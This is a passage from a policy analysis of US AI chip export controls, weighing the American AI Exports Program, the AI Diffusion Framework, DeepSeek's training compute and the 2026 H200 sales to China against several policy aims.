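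Download counts are a weak measure of how much a model is used. An automated program may download the same model thousands of times while testing software, while a company that serves a million customers may need to download it only once. Developers also earn nothing directly from downloads. DeepSeek, for example, receives no payment when a foreign company runs its models on rented Nvidia chips, although it may gain influence over how that company's engineers build their products.

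Counts of developers have the same weakness, because companies often include anyone who has registered for a programming tool. The quality of the tools is a better guide. Epoch considers Huawei's CANN years behind Nvidia's CUDA, and programmers outside China have little reason to learn CANN while few Huawei chips are available to them. The United States therefore leads among people who program AI chips, though many developers who build on open-weight models start from a Chinese one.

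| What an analyst counts | Figure | Country ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power, by chip designer | About 95% American, end of 2025 | United States |
| AI chip output, 2026 | Huawei under 4% of Nvidia | United States |
| Ownership of AI computing power | Chinese companies just over 5%, end of 2025 | United States |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | Chinese open-weight models about 13%, year to late 2025 | United States |
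| Downloads of new open-weight models | Chinese companies 17%, American companies 16%, year to August 2025 | China |
| Programming tools for AI chips | CANN years behind CUDA | United States |

The US share also depends on what counts as American technology. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, with memory largely from South Korea. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* compares China with the United States and its main partners as a group, at each layer of the AI stack. That is a sensible way to judge whether China could displace the group, but it treats a French or Japanese success as a win, which an official who cares only about American sales would consider a loss.

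### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, that made it active policy to promote the use of American technology abroad. The order aims to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries." It created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications.

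The Commerce Department had received 78 applications to the US AI export program by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times as many as expected. Officials at the event where he spoke worried that they lacked the staff to carry out the government's growing commercial diplomacy.

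On 16 November the department named the first 33 groups. According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), American diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign governments from a "menu", and a package that a buyer chooses gets faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Under a later executive order, the government now calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, so the program has become the American SI Exports Program.

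A second phase opened for applications on 30 November. Companies can now apply to support a single deal, and the U.S. Department of Commerce requires them to supply only the layers that the deal needs. This should suit buyers who want American chips but prefer to choose their own models, including Chinese ones. It would then raise the American share of chips but do little to raise the American share of the other layers.

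The 78 applications show that American companies want to sell abroad with government help, which was never in much doubt. A package listed by the program may still not sell, and if it does, the sale might have happened anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the program to approve deals that industry would pursue without it. A better test would be how often buyers in countries with a serious offer from Huawei or Alibaba chose an American package after Washington improved the terms.

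### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration had already tried to combine wide adoption of US technology with limits on where computing power could build up. Its AI Diffusion Framework, published in January 2025, divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy American chips almost freely. China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained largely cut off. About 120 other countries could buy chips up to a cap. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, notes that this last group included close partners such as Israel, India and Singapore.

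The standard cap for each country in the middle group was 790 million TPP over three years. At 15,800 TPP for an H100, that is

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

Small orders did not count towards the cap, and companies that met strict security conditions could exceed it. An approved American cloud company could build in these countries if it kept at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and the 18 allies together. It could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country in the middle group. A company with a million H100-equivalents could therefore put up to 70,000 in India, but no more than 250,000 in all 120 countries combined.

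Under these rules, a country in the middle group could have plenty of American computing power for hospitals, banks and universities, while the largest clusters would mostly stay in the United States and allied countries. The administration also hoped to make it harder for Chinese companies to get chips through third countries. The caps would have worried an official who wanted more American chips in use, but one who counted only the countries using them might have been content with the Framework.

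The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the Framework, just before companies had to start complying. A BIS spokesperson told MeriTalk that the Framework was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic, and would stymie American innovation." Sacks complained that it had treated diffusion as "a dirty word," and said diffusion is how technology companies win. He still wanted to keep advanced chips from America's adversaries.

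Critics feared that countries which reached their caps would turn to Huawei, but the Framework ended before this could be tested. In the short run, Huawei could not have supplied many of them. If all 120 countries had filled their standard caps, they would have held the equivalent of 6 million H100s, about ten times Huawei's entire 2025 output, even if all its chips had been 910Cs. The caps would have affected only countries with very large plans, such as the Gulf states and India, but those countries could also best afford to support a new supplier for years.

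Qatar would have been one of them. If QAI's 100,000 chips are as fast as Nvidia's B200, they have the computing power of 250,000 H100s, five times the standard national cap, so the company would have needed special permission. The 200,000 chips for American operators would equal 500,000 H100s, which several large cloud companies could perhaps have shared without breaking the 7 per cent rule. Much of what Washington now allows through individual deals might therefore have been possible under the Framework, but with tighter limits on locally owned clusters.

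### What the controls have cost American companies

ITIF opposes broad controls because it thinks the American market alone is too small to pay for each new generation of chips. It argues that losing sales in China leaves chip companies with less to spend on research and gives Chinese rivals a protected market. ITIF supports controls on the most advanced chipmaking machines because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." But it weakens its argument by overstating what Nvidia could sell under the old rules. It describes the H20 as comparable to the H100, though the H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's peak speed.

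*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, provides the most careful evidence on lost trade. It uses monthly trade records from January 2017 to August 2024 for 32 categories of chips, machines and materials. The paper compares the change in sales of controlled goods to China after each new US measure with the change in sales of other goods, and in sales to other countries, over the same period. This removes the effect of changes that affected all trade with China or all sales of a product.

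| Exports to China | Change that Bonnet and colleagues attribute to the controls |
|---|---|
| US chips | −21% |
| US chipmaking equipment | No statistically significant change |
| Chipmaking equipment from the other economies studied | +66.2% |
| EU chipmaking equipment | +139% |
| Japanese chipmaking equipment | +65% |

The increase in equipment from other countries was worth about $11.45 billion a year. American equipment sales did not measurably fall, so this does not appear to be business that American companies lost to European and Japanese ones. Bonnet and colleagues suggest that Chinese manufacturers bought heavily from other suppliers in case further restrictions followed. American companies' share of the Chinese market can shrink even if their sales do not. For example, if they had supplied 20 of every 100 machines and everyone else then sold 66 per cent more, the American share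 would have fallen to about 13 per cent.

The 21 per cent fall in chip exports is less certain because it is only weakly statistically significant. It is also a poor measure of Nvidia's sales, because the trade categories include many ordinary chips and Nvidia's AI chips count as Taiwanese exports when they go to China straight from TSMC. Taiwan's chip exports to China did fall after the controls. The study covers only short-term effects and ends before the H20 restrictions of 2025.

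American companies report larger losses. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, cites a July survey by the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China. Among companies waiting for export licences, 82 per cent said suppliers outside the United States offered comparable products. Seventy-three per cent had lost sales to Chinese competitors because of delays, and 36 per cent had lost at least tens of millions of dollars.

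Only 31 companies answered the survey, and the 82 per cent could represent as few as nine out of 11. The companies came from health care, energy and manufacturing as well as technology, so the products were often not AI chips. Many of the losses also came from slow paperwork. BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, and it could shorten that without allowing more chips into China. Seth's *US firms pay price for Trump’s China tariffs, export controls, study finds* reports that nearly half of the 175 respondents to a larger survey by the same council said that US export controls and sanctions had affected them. The council has an interest in looser rules, but its members are also the most likely to know which sales they lost.

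### When the seller is short of chips

Nvidia's accounts show little sign of the damage that ITIF predicts, despite the sharp fall in its shipments to China. On 17 November 2026, the company announced record quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua.

A company that can sell every chip it makes loses little when the government closes one market to it. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips, customers in China want 20, and customers elsewhere want 110. If the government bans sales to China, Nvidia can still sell all 100 elsewhere. If customers elsewhere want only 90, the ban leaves Nvidia with 10 unsold chips that it could have sold in China. Even in the first case, the ban may lower prices a little because fewer customers are competing for the same supply.

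Nvidia's reported $5.5 billion loss on the H20 was different, because the government restricted the chip after Nvidia had already made it. Nvidia could not easily sell its stock to customers who were free to buy something much faster. An earlier decision would have avoided much of the loss.

The supply argument is weaker over several years, because Nvidia could order more factory capacity if it were sure of Chinese demand. It would also have more customers to fall back on if spending on AI slowed elsewhere. If Huang's $50 billion for the Chinese market is an annual figure and Nvidia won all of it on top of its current sales, its revenue would rise by about 11 per cent. That would matter to shareholders, but Nvidia doubled its revenue in a year and is unlikely to cut its research for lack of that money. Losing Chinese sales is a greater risk for small equipment makers with few customers outside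 China.

### Controls on China and controls on third countries

A supply shortage also means that two quite different restrictions can leave the American share of the world's chips unchanged. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which American companies make 95 chips, Chinese companies make five, and both sell everything:

| | No controls | Ban on sales to China | Cap on third countries |
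|---|---|---|---|
| US chips in the United States | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| US chips in third countries | 20 | 25 | 10 |
| US chips in China | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Chinese chips in third countries | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Chinese chips in China | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| US share of the world | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| US share in third countries | 100% | 100% | 83% |

The ban on China frees five chips for third countries, which could help an official who wants those countries to build on American technology. The cap keeps ten chips at home and gives Chinese companies their first foreign customers. Sacks's test of global compute would not distinguish between the two policies, so an official who cares about adoption should measure the American share in third countries, or the number of countries where most chips are American.

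Some evidence suggests that controls on China also keep Chinese chips in China. Bonnet and colleagues found that China's exports of the controlled types of chip fell by about 18 per cent relative to other goods after the US measures, even as its factories produced more. They think Chinese customers bought the extra output. This comparison is simpler than the one behind their main results, and most of the chips are not AI chips, but the finding is consistent with Huawei's difficulty in supplying customers abroad.

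A Chinese company that runs a chatbot for users in Indonesia needs chips to generate every answer, so a shortage limits how many foreign users it can serve. This limit does not apply if the company releases an open-weight model, because the users then supply the chips, many of them American. The controls may even have encouraged Chinese developers to release their models this way, since that lets them reach customers they do not have the computing power to serve.

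## DeepSeek's models and the H200 sales judged by each aim

Two episodes come up in almost every argument about the chip controls. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched the best American one, apparently at very little cost, and in December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. DeepSeek's models are evidence about the restrictions already in place. The H200 decision changed the restrictions, so it has to be compared with what would have happened if Washington had kept refusing licences.

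### The chips behind V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which it built on V3 and trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report.

Nvidia has said that DeepSeek acquired its H800s lawfully, presumably before BIS restricted the chip in October 2023. V3 is therefore good evidence about the first version of the controls, which allowed sales of a chip with the H100's full peak speed. It is much weaker evidence about the later rules, because a ban on new sales does not remove chips already in data centres.

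The run was also small. Nvidia sold about 116,000 H800s to China, by ChinaTalk's count, and DeepSeek used fewer than 2 per cent of that number for V3. Washington could not have prevented a run of that size by limiting China's total computing power unless it set the limit so low that hardly any Chinese company could use AI chips.

The H800's weakness was its slower connections to other chips. Its fastest links carry 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for an H100. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication and arranged the work so that the others kept calculating while data moved between chips. DeepSeek therefore lost at most about 15 per cent of each chip's processing units to the slower links, though working around them took a lot of skilled engineering.

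DeepSeek also had other chips. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that the company and its parent, a hedge fund, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. If the other 30,000 were H20s, the total was about 24,500 H100-equivalents. Nvidia could not legally sell H100s to China, so if SemiAnalysis is right, DeepSeek either rented them abroad or got them in breach of the controls. A US official later alleged that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s, but Nvidia disputed this.

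### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek's famous cost figure is a simple multiplication:

2.788 million H800-hours × $2 an hour = $5.576 million

The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek stated that its cost figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. R1's additional training cost about $294,000, according to DeepSeek's September 2025 paper in *Nature*.

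Many people compared the $5.6 million with the entire budgets of American AI companies, which include all of those things. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then, as investors wondered whether developers would still need so many chips.

For judging the controls, the number of operations is more useful than the price. A common approximation is

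training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, so training it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the 10²⁵ that ten thousand H100s could perform in a month. With the equivalent of 24,500 H100s, DeepSeek could run many experiments besides the final training run, and those experiments probably used most of its computing power.

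### Failure, or proof that the controls bind

John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution argued in a January 2025 article, *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*, that the controls had given Chinese engineers a strong reason to do more with less computing power. He judged the controls by whether they preserved a US lead in AI models, and compared the outcome with one in which China had more chips but less efficient methods. By that comparison, the controls might even have shortened the lead.

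The controls shortened America's lead only if the pressure to economise helped DeepSeek more than having fewer chips hurt it. That is possible, since people with plenty of hardware may not bother to economise. But some of DeepSeek's work only made up for the H800's slow links, and would have been less useful to a company with H100s. The rest would have been useful on any number of chips. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies with far more hardware could use them too.

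Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued the opposite that same month in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He thought V3 was close to US models seven to ten months older and had cost less to train, though by much less than people had suggested. Training costs for a given capability were falling everywhere, and he thought V3 roughly fit that trend. He expected the most advanced AI to require millions of chips in 2026 or 2027, and believed only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting them.

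Amodei also wanted the US to lead, but he set the decisive date two years later and compared the controls with a world in which Chinese companies could buy as many chips as they could afford. His company competes with DeepSeek, so he has a commercial interest in the controls. The Institute for Progress estimates that China had 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. The country as a whole therefore has millions, but no known Chinese laboratory has close to that many. Kaplan's disclosures about the size of Anthropic's training runs also suggest that a single frontier run needed fewer chips than Amodei's argument seemed to imply.

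A third group judged the controls by their effect on competition between American and Chinese companies. On an earnings call in May 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that export restrictions had strengthened Chinese competitors and weakened American companies, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). His argument assumes that Chinese developers would have kept buying from Nvidia without the restrictions. DeepSeek's V3 fits this argument poorly because the company trained it on Nvidia's chips.

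### Chip shortages and V4

DeepSeek has repeatedly complained of having too little computing power. In a 2024 interview, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the ban on advanced chips his real problem. He estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because he thought their model designs and their use of data were each about half as efficient. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower general knowledge to its being trained with less computation than leading closed models.

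When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said that a shortage of high-end computing power limited how much it could offer of V4 Pro, the larger version. It expected to cut the price sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume. This is better evidence that the controls constrain DeepSeek than Liang's remark is, because a company might blame a chip shortage for a weak model but has less reason to invent a shortage that forces it to turn customers away.

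DeepSeek trained V4 Pro, which uses 49 billion parameters per token, on about 33 trillion tokens. By the same formula as before, this took close to 10²⁵ operations, about three times as many as V3. Chip scarcity evidently did not stop DeepSeek's training runs from growing.

It is less certain which chips DeepSeek used. Its technical report on V4 describes software that DeepSeek tested on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but does not identify the hardware for the full training run. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US government has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The official gave no public proof.

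Whether the controls met several of their aims depends on which chips DeepSeek used. If it used smuggled Blackwells, enforcement failed, but the company still depended on American hardware. If it used Huawei's chips, enforcement may have worked well, and that dependence was ending. DeepSeek more likely used smuggled Blackwells for most of the training, since it had earlier failed to train R2 on Huawei's chips, but it could also have used older Nvidia chips it acquired legally.

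| Aim | What DeepSeek's models show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the US lead as large as possible | R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics about four months after o1's preview; CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind | The US kept a lead, but of months and not years |
| Limit China's computing power | V3 needed only 2,048 chips; DeepSeek could not serve all the demand for V4 Pro | The controls limited use more than training |
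| Keep advanced computing from China's military | A Chinese military unit asked for a system compatible with DeepSeek's models about two months after R1 | Failure, through a civilian company |
| Keep China's developers on US chips | DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's chips and was relying on Huawei to expand its service for V4 | A partial success that was weakening |
| Spread US technology worldwide | Anyone can run the models, often on US chips | A setback for US models but not for US chips |

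The Wire China attributed a stricter aim to Gina Raimondo, which was to stop China from developing frontier models. R1 came close enough to the frontier for the controls to count as a failure by that aim. R1 is easier to reconcile with Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead, because it does not show that a different policy would have produced a larger one.

### The terms of the H200 rule

Trump announced on his social network in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200 chips in China. He said that sales would be limited to "approved customers" and carry a 25 per cent surcharge, and that President Xi Jinping had responded favourably, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the new licensing policy in January, it said the sales were meant to strengthen national security.

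The full terms are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, officials now review applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The H200 is well within both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800, and AMD's competing MI325X also falls within them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify.

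An exporter who wants this treatment has to meet several conditions. It must show that sales to China won't delay any American customer's order, and that its manufacturers won't divert capacity from equally or more advanced chips for the United States. There is also a cap:

TPP of the product sent to China and Macau ≤ 50% of the TPP of the same product shipped to US customers

This allows China one H200 for every two H200s that American customers have received. BIS counts from the first US shipment to the date of the application. If American companies had received two million H200s in that period, Nvidia could send China one million.

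China could end up with more H200s in operation than the United States without breaking the cap, because the cap doesn't shrink when American companies retire theirs, which Tang and Tran report they are already doing. The cap also doesn't keep China to half of America's computing power, or to any other share of it, because most of what Nvidia now sells in the United States is newer and faster than the H200.

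An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter claims. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to import the chips into the United States for testing and pay a 25 per cent tariff on them. The rule itself does not include this charge. The government may have chosen to tax the chips as imports because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia said in its report for the quarter to 26 July that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers.

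The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, or for anyone on the Entity List. Nobody in those groups may use the chips remotely either. The exporter must describe how the buyer checks its customers and secures its building, and list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

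If the buyer rents out computing power, BIS also requires the exporter to verify that nobody will pass the parameters of models trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission. Taken literally, this would stop a developer from publishing the weights of a model it trained on rented H200s. The rule has no such requirement for a developer that trains on its own H200s and doesn't rent them out. Alibaba or DeepSeek could therefore train a model on its own H200s and publish it while obeying every condition, and China's military would be free to download it.

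BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres in third countries, so a Chinese company could get a licence for H200s in Shanghai more easily than for the same chips in Malaysia. This policy suits the aim of selling chips directly and discouraging evasion better than the aim of keeping computing power where Washington could later withdraw it, because US officials cannot shut down a data centre in Shanghai.

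### How many chips China could have bought

Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese companies buy just under one million H200s, which they describe as more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make in 2026. A million H200s would have added over a third to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted at the end of 2025.

Later figures show a smaller gap between the H200s and Chinese production. Epoch expects Huawei's 2026 output to equal about 880,000 H100s, so the H200s would have provided only about 14 per cent more computing power than Huawei's chips. They would still have roughly doubled the computing power available to Chinese companies from Huawei's output that year, with better software and more memory than most of Huawei's chips.

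The net gain would have been smaller, because a company with its own H200s may rent fewer chips abroad, as Tang and Tran point out, and has less need to buy from smugglers. If every million H200s replaced 300,000 rented or smuggled H100-equivalents, China's computing power would rise by only 700,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody has measured how many rented or smuggled chips the H200s would replace.

### What Nvidia shipped and Beijing blocked

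For months no H200s arrived in China. Reuters reported in January that China had agreed to import several hundred thousand (cited in Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). But on 24 February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any there (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Three weeks later Huang said that Nvidia had licences for "many customers in China" and was restarting production (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China*, 2026).

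By mid-May, Washington had licensed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, or about 750,000 in total. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reports that none had received any, because Beijing had told its technology companies to wait.

The first shipments came in the quarter to 26 July. Nvidia said they made up less than 1 per cent of its $89 billion data-centre revenue. It said Chinese government restrictions had kept it from selling all the chips it had licences for, and it took a $0.4 billion charge for surplus H200 stock and purchase commitments.

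Beijing began to let in some chips during the summer. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips, more than the 75,000 reported in May, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. In November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland.

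On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), also a Reuters report. The announcement came a day after the new rule on remote access, but no public evidence connects the two.

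Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with the reported 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. Its licensed sales up to 25 October came to less than $3.3 billion. If each chip sold for $25,000, that would be about 130,000 H200s at most, whereas 600,000 would have brought in $15 billion. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales, or intermediaries had bought them elsewhere. Reuters' two sources may also have overestimated the number. The sales figure is more reliable because Nvidia reported it to investors.

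If 600,000 H200s are indeed in storage, more than seven times the computing power of Huawei's Horinger campus is going unused. That suits an official who wants China to have less computing power. But American customers cannot use the chips either, while Nvidia is unable to meet demand, and BIS wrote its supply conditions to prevent that kind of loss.

### Beijing's conditions

The Chinese government was trying to get some benefit from the H200 without letting companies rely on it. The Information reported in July, according to AsiaOne, that officials would let companies buy a limited number of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted them to run finished models on Chinese chips. Nvidia's software and fast connections help most in training.

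Tang and Tran add that Beijing reportedly made some approvals conditional on buying Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30. If that means seven Chinese chips for every three foreign ones, a company that wanted 75,000 H200s would also have to buy 175,000 Chinese chips. If all ten licensed companies wanted that many H200s, they would have to buy 1.75 million Chinese chips, which is more than Huawei's expected output for 2026.

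Washington had hoped that the H200 would compete with Huawei's chips, but under such a rule from Beijing, American licences would also bring Huawei orders. Huawei's share of these companies' purchases could hardly fall much, because other Chinese chipmakers are much smaller, and it would have guaranteed customers for as long as the companies wanted Nvidia's chips.

Chinese companies still wanted American chips. By the end of October, dealers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker but can be exported. The order was worth over $35 billion at list price. If each card falls just below the main threshold of 4,800 TPP, the order would equal the processing performance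 of about 900,000 H100s, nearly as many as the whole H200 allowance. The cards would be less useful for training large models, and Beijing might block them too. But the order suggests that Nvidia could keep many Chinese developers on its software without selling any H200s.

### The H200 decision under the five aims

The observed effects in this table run to the end of November 2026:

| Aim | Predicted effect | Observed effect | Verdict |
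|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the US lead as large as possible | A shorter lead, as Chinese laboratories train better models | None that anyone could identify so soon after the first deliveries | A small setback at most |
| Limit China's computing power | Up to a million more H100-equivalents | Probably no more than 130,000 sold | A small setback, and a large one if Beijing admits the chips in Hong Kong |
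| Keep advanced computing from China's military | No direct sales, but better civilian models for the military to adopt | H200s at a university close to military research, by an unknown route | Unproven |
| Keep China's developers on US chips | A lower share for Huawei | Huawei's share rose to 28% in the first half of the year | Not achieved |
| Spread US technology worldwide | More US chips in use and more revenue for Nvidia | $2.4 billion in the best quarter | Almost no effect |

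The first row could change, because a company that received 10,000 H200s in September might use them for a model released in 2027. Ten thousand H200s are enough to complete a training run on the scale of V4 Pro in about a month, so even these small deliveries may matter to a laboratory that had few good chips before.

The verdict on the military aim is uncertain because outsiders cannot check whether buyers follow the licence conditions. Tang and Tran consider it very difficult to verify who uses a chip inside China, where buyers can move the hardware or hide behind shell companies. The H200s at the university may have been smuggled, in which case they are evidence about how well the controls are enforced, not about the licences.

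The H200 sales cannot have caused Huawei's rise in the first half of 2026, because Nvidia had shipped hardly any H200s by then. But the rise does show that offering H200s was not enough to stop Chinese companies from turning to Huawei. The $2.4 billion in the last row was about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres in the same quarter.

Tang and Tran concluded in February that the sales would help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power in the short term but would not achieve the long-term goal of keeping them on American chips. They found no sign that the policy was changing China's push for self-reliance, and thought the H200 might serve as a "temporary bridge" while China expanded its own production.

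The second part of that judgement has held up well. The first part has so far come true only on a small scale, because Beijing valued self-reliance enough to turn away most of the chips. If the policy gives China more computing power only when Beijing decides it needs some, Washington has let the government it wants to restrain control the timing.

### The case for the sales

In remarks prepared for a House interview on 1 December, Huang argued that restrictions keeping Nvidia out of China could leave Huawei with a protected home market in which to expand its production, technology and standards. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said, according to EconoTimes. Huawei had used its huge home market to become the world's largest supplier of mobile network equipment before Washington tried to stop it. Huang has also said that Huawei is "flourishing in our absence" and now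 exporting its technology, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*.

The comparison with 5G is weaker than it looks because Huawei could have its chips made in Taiwan and buy memory from any supplier when it was building its lead in mobile networks. Its AI chip business has neither advantage. Huawei also doesn't need protection from competition with Nvidia as long as it sells every AI chip it makes.

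Beijing's behaviour supports Huang's case better than 5G does. The Chinese government held back hundreds of thousands of H200s while Chinese companies were paying triple the old price for servers. If the chips simply made China stronger, it would presumably have let them all in. Chinese officials apparently believe that large purchases from Nvidia would slow their domestic chipmakers, as supporters of the sales have been saying. On this view Washington loses little by offering the chips, because China will either become more dependent by accepting them or be left short of chips by refusing.

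That holds only if China has to accept all the chips or none. Beijing could admit a limited number for training and reserve other work for Chinese chips, which would relieve its worst shortage and still protect Huawei. Ten companies with 10,000 or 20,000 H200s each would have enough for serious training runs while buying most of their hardware at home. In that case, the offer lets China buy H200s whenever its laboratories fall too far behind, an option it would not otherwise have had.

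Critics of the sales often judge them by a different aim, which is to keep Chinese laboratories from catching up. Amodei wrote in July that the United States "should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China," and Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes opponents who wanted to deny Chinese laboratories computing power. When Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, its chairman, Tim Scott, said the race was "not simply about market share," according to Hendrix. Evidence that the H200 had reduced Huawei's market share would not satisfy any of these critics if the chip had also helped a Chinese laboratory catch up.

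The dependence argument remains largely untested because Chinese developers received too few H200s to show whether access would reduce their interest in Huawei. For a fair test, Beijing would have to lift its import limits for a year or two. Researchers could then check whether the companies that got the most H200s ordered fewer Huawei chips and put less work into Huawei's software. Washington would have to accept up to a million more H100-equivalents in China before the results were known.

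## Which aims can be pursued together

Officials can sometimes serve two aims of the chip controls with one rule. If a Chinese laboratory has fewer chips, for example, China's compute stock is smaller and the US lead is probably longer. Other aims pull against each other, and a government that wants both has to decide how much of one to give up. These are the main pairs:

| Pair of aims | How they interact | Reason |
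|---|---|---|
| Longer US lead; smaller Chinese compute stock | Usually together | Chinese laboratories with fewer chips can run fewer experiments |
| Smaller Chinese compute stock; less capable military AI | Loosely together | The military adopts civilian models, but needs few chips to run them |
| Smaller Chinese compute stock; lower share for Huawei | Conflict over Nvidia's sales, together over machines and memory | Nvidia's chips take share from Huawei but add to China's stock; a lack of foreign machines and memory reduces Huawei's output |
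| Smaller Chinese compute stock; wider use of US technology | Conflict in third countries | Licences that keep chips from Chinese tenants also delay other buyers |
| Lower share for Huawei; wider use of US technology | Usually together | A sale to a Chinese company counts towards both |
| Longer US lead; wider use of US technology | Conflict over models | The more people can use a US model, the easier it is to copy its outputs |

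Anthropic faced the last of these conflicts in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies majority-owned by entities in China or other restricted regions, wherever those companies operate. Its head of national security policy described the change to the Senate (Chhabra 2025). Anthropic gave up some foreign customers to make its models harder for Chinese developers to use.

The conflict between China's compute stock and Huawei's share depends on how many Huawei chips each extra Nvidia chip replaces. Suppose Huawei and Nvidia each sell 40 equally fast chips in China, and Washington then lets Nvidia sell 20 more:

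| Huawei chips replaced | Total sold in China | Huawei's sales | Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 10 | 90 | 30 | 33% |
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 25% |

If the 20 new chips replace none of Huawei's, China gets 20 more chips and Huawei's share falls from 50 to 40 per cent, but Huawei loses no revenue. If each one replaces a Huawei chip, China gets no extra computing power and Huawei loses half its business. The two aims conflict most when Huawei can sell everything it makes, as it apparently could in 2026, and less once it has to compete for customers.

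### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) pursued two of the aims at once in its rule on remote access. In its press release, BIS committed the United States both to promoting American technology worldwide and to keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. It did not say which aim takes priority when they conflict. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule, although BIS administers it.

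The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), states more specifically that the restrictions should "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models on US chips.

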